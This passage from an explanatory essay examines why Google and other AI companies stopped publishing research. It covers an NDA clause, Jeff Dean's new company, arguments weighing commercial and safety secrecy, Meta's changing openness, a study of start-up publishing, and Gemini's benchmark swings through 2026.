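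Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*, Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. Google said it didn't enforce the clause against former employees and had removed it from new employees' contracts. "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility," a spokesperson told the Post, as quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. But Google left the clause in older contracts, and employees wanted it removed from those too. One argued that if Google couldn't enforce the clause, it must be there to intimidate people.

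The employees have a reasonable point, because an executive's assurance doesn't bind the company the way a contract binds the employee, and a later executive could disagree. British law protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, whatever their contracts say, but it may not protect a researcher who simply thinks Google is moving too fast. The reports don't identify anyone Google has sued or threatened under the clause.

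### Dean's departure

Dean left Google in August 2026, after nearly 27 years. On August 5, Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind shakeup* that Dean was founding a company called Discovery Loop with Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat, and that Hassabis was handing over leadership of Google DeepMind. Dean and Vinyals had led the technical work on Gemini. Shares in Google's parent company fell 4% that day, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) in *只失业了一秒钟！离开谷歌后，“AI教父”创业了* (2026).

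Discovery Loop wants to build an AI system that does research largely by itself. The system would propose a hypothesis, design an experiment, run it on computers, analyze the result and start again. Google is a founding investor and will supply computing power. Ifeng reported that the two companies also plan to do research together.

Discovery Loop doesn't appear to have announced a publication policy. It is an American public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits, but this status doesn't require it to publish anything. Its founders know the value of open publication from their own careers. Dean and Ghemawat wrote the MapReduce paper, and Vinyals and Le wrote an influential 2014 paper on translation with Ilya Sutskever, later of OpenAI. If their system makes discoveries, they will have to decide whether to publish only the discoveries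 or also how the system works. Google, an investor and research partner, may have a say in that decision.

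## Arguments for and against holding research back

### Why a company gives research away

Before Google changed its policy, Brian Kihoon Lee, a researcher who writes the blog Modern Descartes, worked out the commercial case for and against publishing. He drafted his essay in December 2022, while he still worked at Google Brain, and asked why a company would spend vast sums on open-ended research and then give the results to everyone.

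Part of Lee's answer was prestige, which helps with hiring. When he was looking for a job some years earlier, he didn't consider Apple because it had so little presence in machine learning. A company that needs several thousand engineers in the field can justify paying a few well-known scientists to publish. But fame makes those scientists more expensive to keep, and Lee thought companies cutting their recruiting budgets would also spend less on them.

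Publishing also gives away less than it seems to, because researchers can quit and take their knowledge with them. Lee's subtler reason for publishing, which he called the catalyst theory, was that papers draw other researchers to problems Google wants solved. Google wanted software that handled language better, and its 2014 translation paper and 2017 Transformer paper led universities and other companies to work on the same problem. Google could then use what they found. It stood to gain more than most from general progress because few companies could put a new method in front of a billion users.

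### Counting a rival's gains

Lee thought the catalyst theory worked in "peacetime", when Google only had to gain more from the growth of the field than it spent. In "wartime", Google also had to consider how much its competitors gained. OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft had created a competitor with enough customers and computing power to use new methods on Google's scale. Lee concluded that the theory was "almost certainly dead at Google".

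His essay has no numbers, but an invented example illustrates the argument. Suppose that publishing a paper costs Google 2, raises Google's gains by 10 and raises a rival's gains by 20. If Google counts only its own gain, it comes out 8 ahead and publishes. Now suppose that every unit the rival gains counts as a loss of $w$ to Google, perhaps because the rival will spend the money on taking Google's customers. Publishing is then worth

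$$10 - 2 - 20w = 8 - 20w.$$

At $w = 0.2$, publishing is worth 4. At $w = 0.4$ it is worth nothing, and at any higher weight Google does better to withhold the paper. Changing the weight does not change how useful the paper itself is to Google.

Noam Shazeer's answer when Patel asked him about the Transformer amounts to an argument for giving little weight to OpenAI's gains as a reason to hold research back. Shazeer said that AI was about as far from a "fixed pie" as anything could be, and that he expected enormous growth in wealth and health. In a fast-growing market, OpenAI can gain a great deal without taking it from Google. Shazeer also thought Google had probably needed to see the size of the opportunity, which other companies' work often reveals. On this view, OpenAI helped Google by showing, at its own expense, that people wanted chatbots.

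This is harder to accept because Google depends on search advertising, which can shrink even as AI as a whole grows. Shazeer was also speaking in December 2024, when Gemini had caught up, and he added, "Thank God Google's doing well as well."

### Knowledge that leaves with the staff

The example assumes that the rival learns nothing if Google doesn't publish. Dean gave a reason to doubt this in a December 2025 interview, *AI sovereignty and talent wars won't slow Google down, chief scientist says* (Hemmadi, 2025). He was discussing competition for staff, not publishing, and said that researchers who change employers may help more companies keep up. They don't take intellectual property with them, but "they know something is possible or roughly how this approach is done".

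If departing staff would bring the rival half of its 20 anyway, publishing adds only 10, and the weight at which Google should withhold the paper doubles to 0.8. Luke Sernau, a Google engineer, made a similar argument in an internal memo that leaked in May 2023. He wrote that Google's researchers regularly left for other companies, so Google should assume that those companies knew everything it knew. Shazeer, for example, left for OpenAI in June 2026, the same week that John Jumper, a Nobel laureate for his work on AlphaFold, left for Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*).

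A new employee still provides less than a paper would, because they may remember that an approach worked but not the settings or the variations that failed. Hiring is also expensive. Hemmadi reports that Meta committed hundreds of millions of dollars to recruiting top researchers. The companies that can afford this are the ones Google most wants to keep its methods from. Universities and small firms, which threaten Google much less, have to wait for the papers.

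Releasing a product also reveals information. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it kept most of the method secret, but anyone could see that a model did better when it reasoned at length before answering. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar results in mathematics and programming, and published an account of its training.

Secrecy may also drive researchers away. According to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, technology companies attracted academics for a decade with high pay and a promise that they could keep publishing, but some asked them to stop after ChatGPT's release. In June 2026, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, was urging researchers to avoid the big technology companies and publish openly (Bratton 2026, *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers*).

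There is little evidence that Google has lost many people because of its limits on publishing. The DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan blamed the 2026 departures on rivals' offers, frustration at being behind, and the hope of getting shares in a company before it went public. Many of those who left went to OpenAI or Anthropic, which are also secretive about how they build their main models, so they probably weren't attracted by the freedom to publish.

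### Papers or products

Lee doubted that publishing was Google's main problem. He wrote that an early lead is worth only as much as a company can turn into products, and he attributed Brain's loss of staff largely to a feeling that Google was sitting on groundbreaking research. He also noted that TensorFlow, Google's free software for building neural networks, had an early lead but was overtaken within a few years by Facebook's PyTorch. PyTorch was also free and open, so Google did not lose that lead by being more open than its rival.

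Dean's account to Patel supports Lee on this. Before ChatGPT existed, Google had an internal chatbot called Meena, and many employees chatted with it over lunch during the pandemic. As a search company, Google judged such systems by how often they got the facts right, and they fell well short. Dean said the company hadn't quite appreciated how useful they could be for tasks people don't use a search engine for, such as getting help with a note to the vet.

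If Google's problem was that it launched products too slowly, it had more reason to keep its methods secret, because faster rivals would profit first from anything it published. Lee raised the more drastic possibility that it might not make sense for Google to fund open-ended research at all if it couldn't turn research into products.

### Safety as a reason for secrecy

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as reasons for not describing how the company had built the model. These reasons call for different policies. Commercial secrecy protects a company from its competitors, so it stops being useful once they have caught up. Secrecy for safety is meant to protect the public from people who would misuse the technology or build it carelessly, and it would make sense even for a company without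 competitors.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that month that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for holding research back. He expected safety to matter more as models became powerful enough to make it easy to cause great harm. He also said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong."

The February 2023 rule fits the commercial reason much better than the safety one, because launching a product doesn't make a dangerous method any safer to describe. Google did raise safety in May, when Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, told the New York Times that the company wanted to think more carefully about giving away details or code, and asked, "Where can that lead to misuse?"

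Concern about criminal misuse is reasonable for a paper on designing toxins. It is a less convincing reason to withhold the number of layers in PaLM 2, which a criminal could not use without a fortune in computing power. A better safety argument is that publishing such details helps more companies build powerful models quickly, perhaps with less care. But Google was also speeding up its product launches, and successful products draw money and competitors into the field too.

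Secrecy can also harm safety, because outsiders need details to check a model's risks. Ben Schmidt of the company Nomic AI told The Verge that people couldn't judge where GPT-4 would fail without knowing what data it was trained on. A study of language models that repeat their training text, which Google had its authors soften in 2020, shows how much such access can matter. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, which anyone could download, and picked out 1,800 passages that the model might have memorized. They confirmed about 600 with help from OpenAI, which could search the training data. If a company keeps its data secret and won't help, outsiders may find a passage on the web but can't be sure that the model learned it there.

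By December 2025 the whole industry was withholding key information, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). A company can let auditors or governments check its models confidentially without publishing everything. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI promised further details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing secrecy against scientific value. Confidential access avoids giving the method to competitors, but the company usually chooses who does the checking, and everyone else has to trust the checkers' findings.

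### Reactions outside Google

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the New York Times in May 2023 that the growing secrecy at Google and OpenAI was a "huge mistake". He argued that consumers and governments would not accept AI controlled by a few powerful American companies. Meta had taken the opposite approach in February 2023, the month of Dean's announcement, when it published a paper on LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The paper listed the share of training data that came from each source. Meta also gave the trained models to researchers who applied for them, and someone soon leaked the models to the public.

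Meta could be open about its AI work without worrying much about what rivals gained, because it earned its money from social media advertising and had no search engine or cloud business for a rival's chatbot to damage. Its policy changed as it spent more on trying to lead in AI. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". That October, The Information reported that Meta had added a further review before its research laboratory could publish papers. In 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first of a new series of models, without letting people download it.

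Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of Iris.ai, a Norwegian start-up that builds AI tools for science, objected to DeepMind's embargo after the Financial Times reported it in April 2025. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), she called it "the end of an era of openness and collaboration in AI research". She found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. The embargo covered "strategic" papers on generative AI, so it might not have applied to a program for biologists. However, DeepMind had already held back the code for AlphaFold 3 for six months in 2024.

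Some AI companies are more secretive than Google. In July 2026, John Ioannidis of Stanford and his team posted a study of 317 AI start-ups that had each reached a value of more than $1 billion. Ioannidis had questioned the blood-testing company Theranos in 2015 over its lack of peer-reviewed research, before its fraud came to light, and he wondered whether AI companies showed a similar pattern. The team counted papers and preprints with a company researcher as first or corresponding author, a sign that the company had done much of the work. China Science Daily's *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (2026) reports that more than half of the companies had none.

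The team found 2,077 publications, and the start-ups accounted for only about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025. OpenAI received nearly 40% of the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the criteria. The study doesn't cover Google, which is not a start-up. It also leaves out blog posts and technical reports, which many companies now prefer to papers.

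Several researchers who commented on the study were not surprised. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas said that patents protect published findings in the drug industry, while AI companies often gain little from disclosing an advance. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta called the Transformer paper a classic warning because Google patented parts of the technology but nobody pays it for them. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, thought that releasing enough code, data or trained models for others to check the results mattered more than whether a company published in a journal or on a blog. Emma Pierson of Berkeley said that both published and secret research could speed up the development of harmful models.

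Abdalla's warning is only partly right. By publishing the Transformer, Google gave a competitor the design behind ChatGPT, but it also benefited from years of other people's improvements to that design, many of them published. Nobody has worked out whether those improvements were worth more to Google than what it lost.

### Google's position since 2023

Google's models did well for a time after it became more secretive. Nolan writes that Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals in late 2025 and led OpenAI to declare a "code red" of its own. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in early 2026 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests run by the company Artificial Analysis.

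Google then fell behind. It promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026 but missed that date and later ones. In August, SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* put Google's odds of reaching the top again at zero. In early September, Google's best model ranked tenth on the index, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026).

Google was back at the top in less than three months. On September 30, Artificial Analysis reported that Google's new model had matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026), and on October 28 it ranked Google first (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By November 17, Google had lost the lead again (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A day later, Gemini 4 Neon ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues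 to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The ranks are more useful than the scores here because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the tests in late October. Argon scored 53 on the old index and 50 on the new one.

Publication policy doesn't explain these swings well, because Google kept the details of its main models secret throughout, while its rank went from first to tenth and back within a year. Other causes fit the timing better. An engineer at DeepMind told Nolan that the trouble began in the summer of 2025, when Google neglected its models' coding abilities because it was preoccupied with protecting search and beating OpenAI at chat. SemiAnalysis blamed the loss of staff and how Google divided its computing power.

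Secrecy could still have helped Google rank higher than it otherwise would have, but there is no similar company that kept publishing to compare it with. OpenAI and Anthropic are secretive too. Chinese companies release more, and in late October their downloadable models trailed the leader by at least 12 points on the index, but American export controls have limited these companies' access to the best chips.

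Tracking individual methods would be more informative. A researcher could record when Google and each rival first used each method, then compare the methods Google published with those it withheld. If rivals took much longer to adopt the withheld methods, secrecy gave Google a longer lead. Only the companies have the necessary records, and they have not released them.
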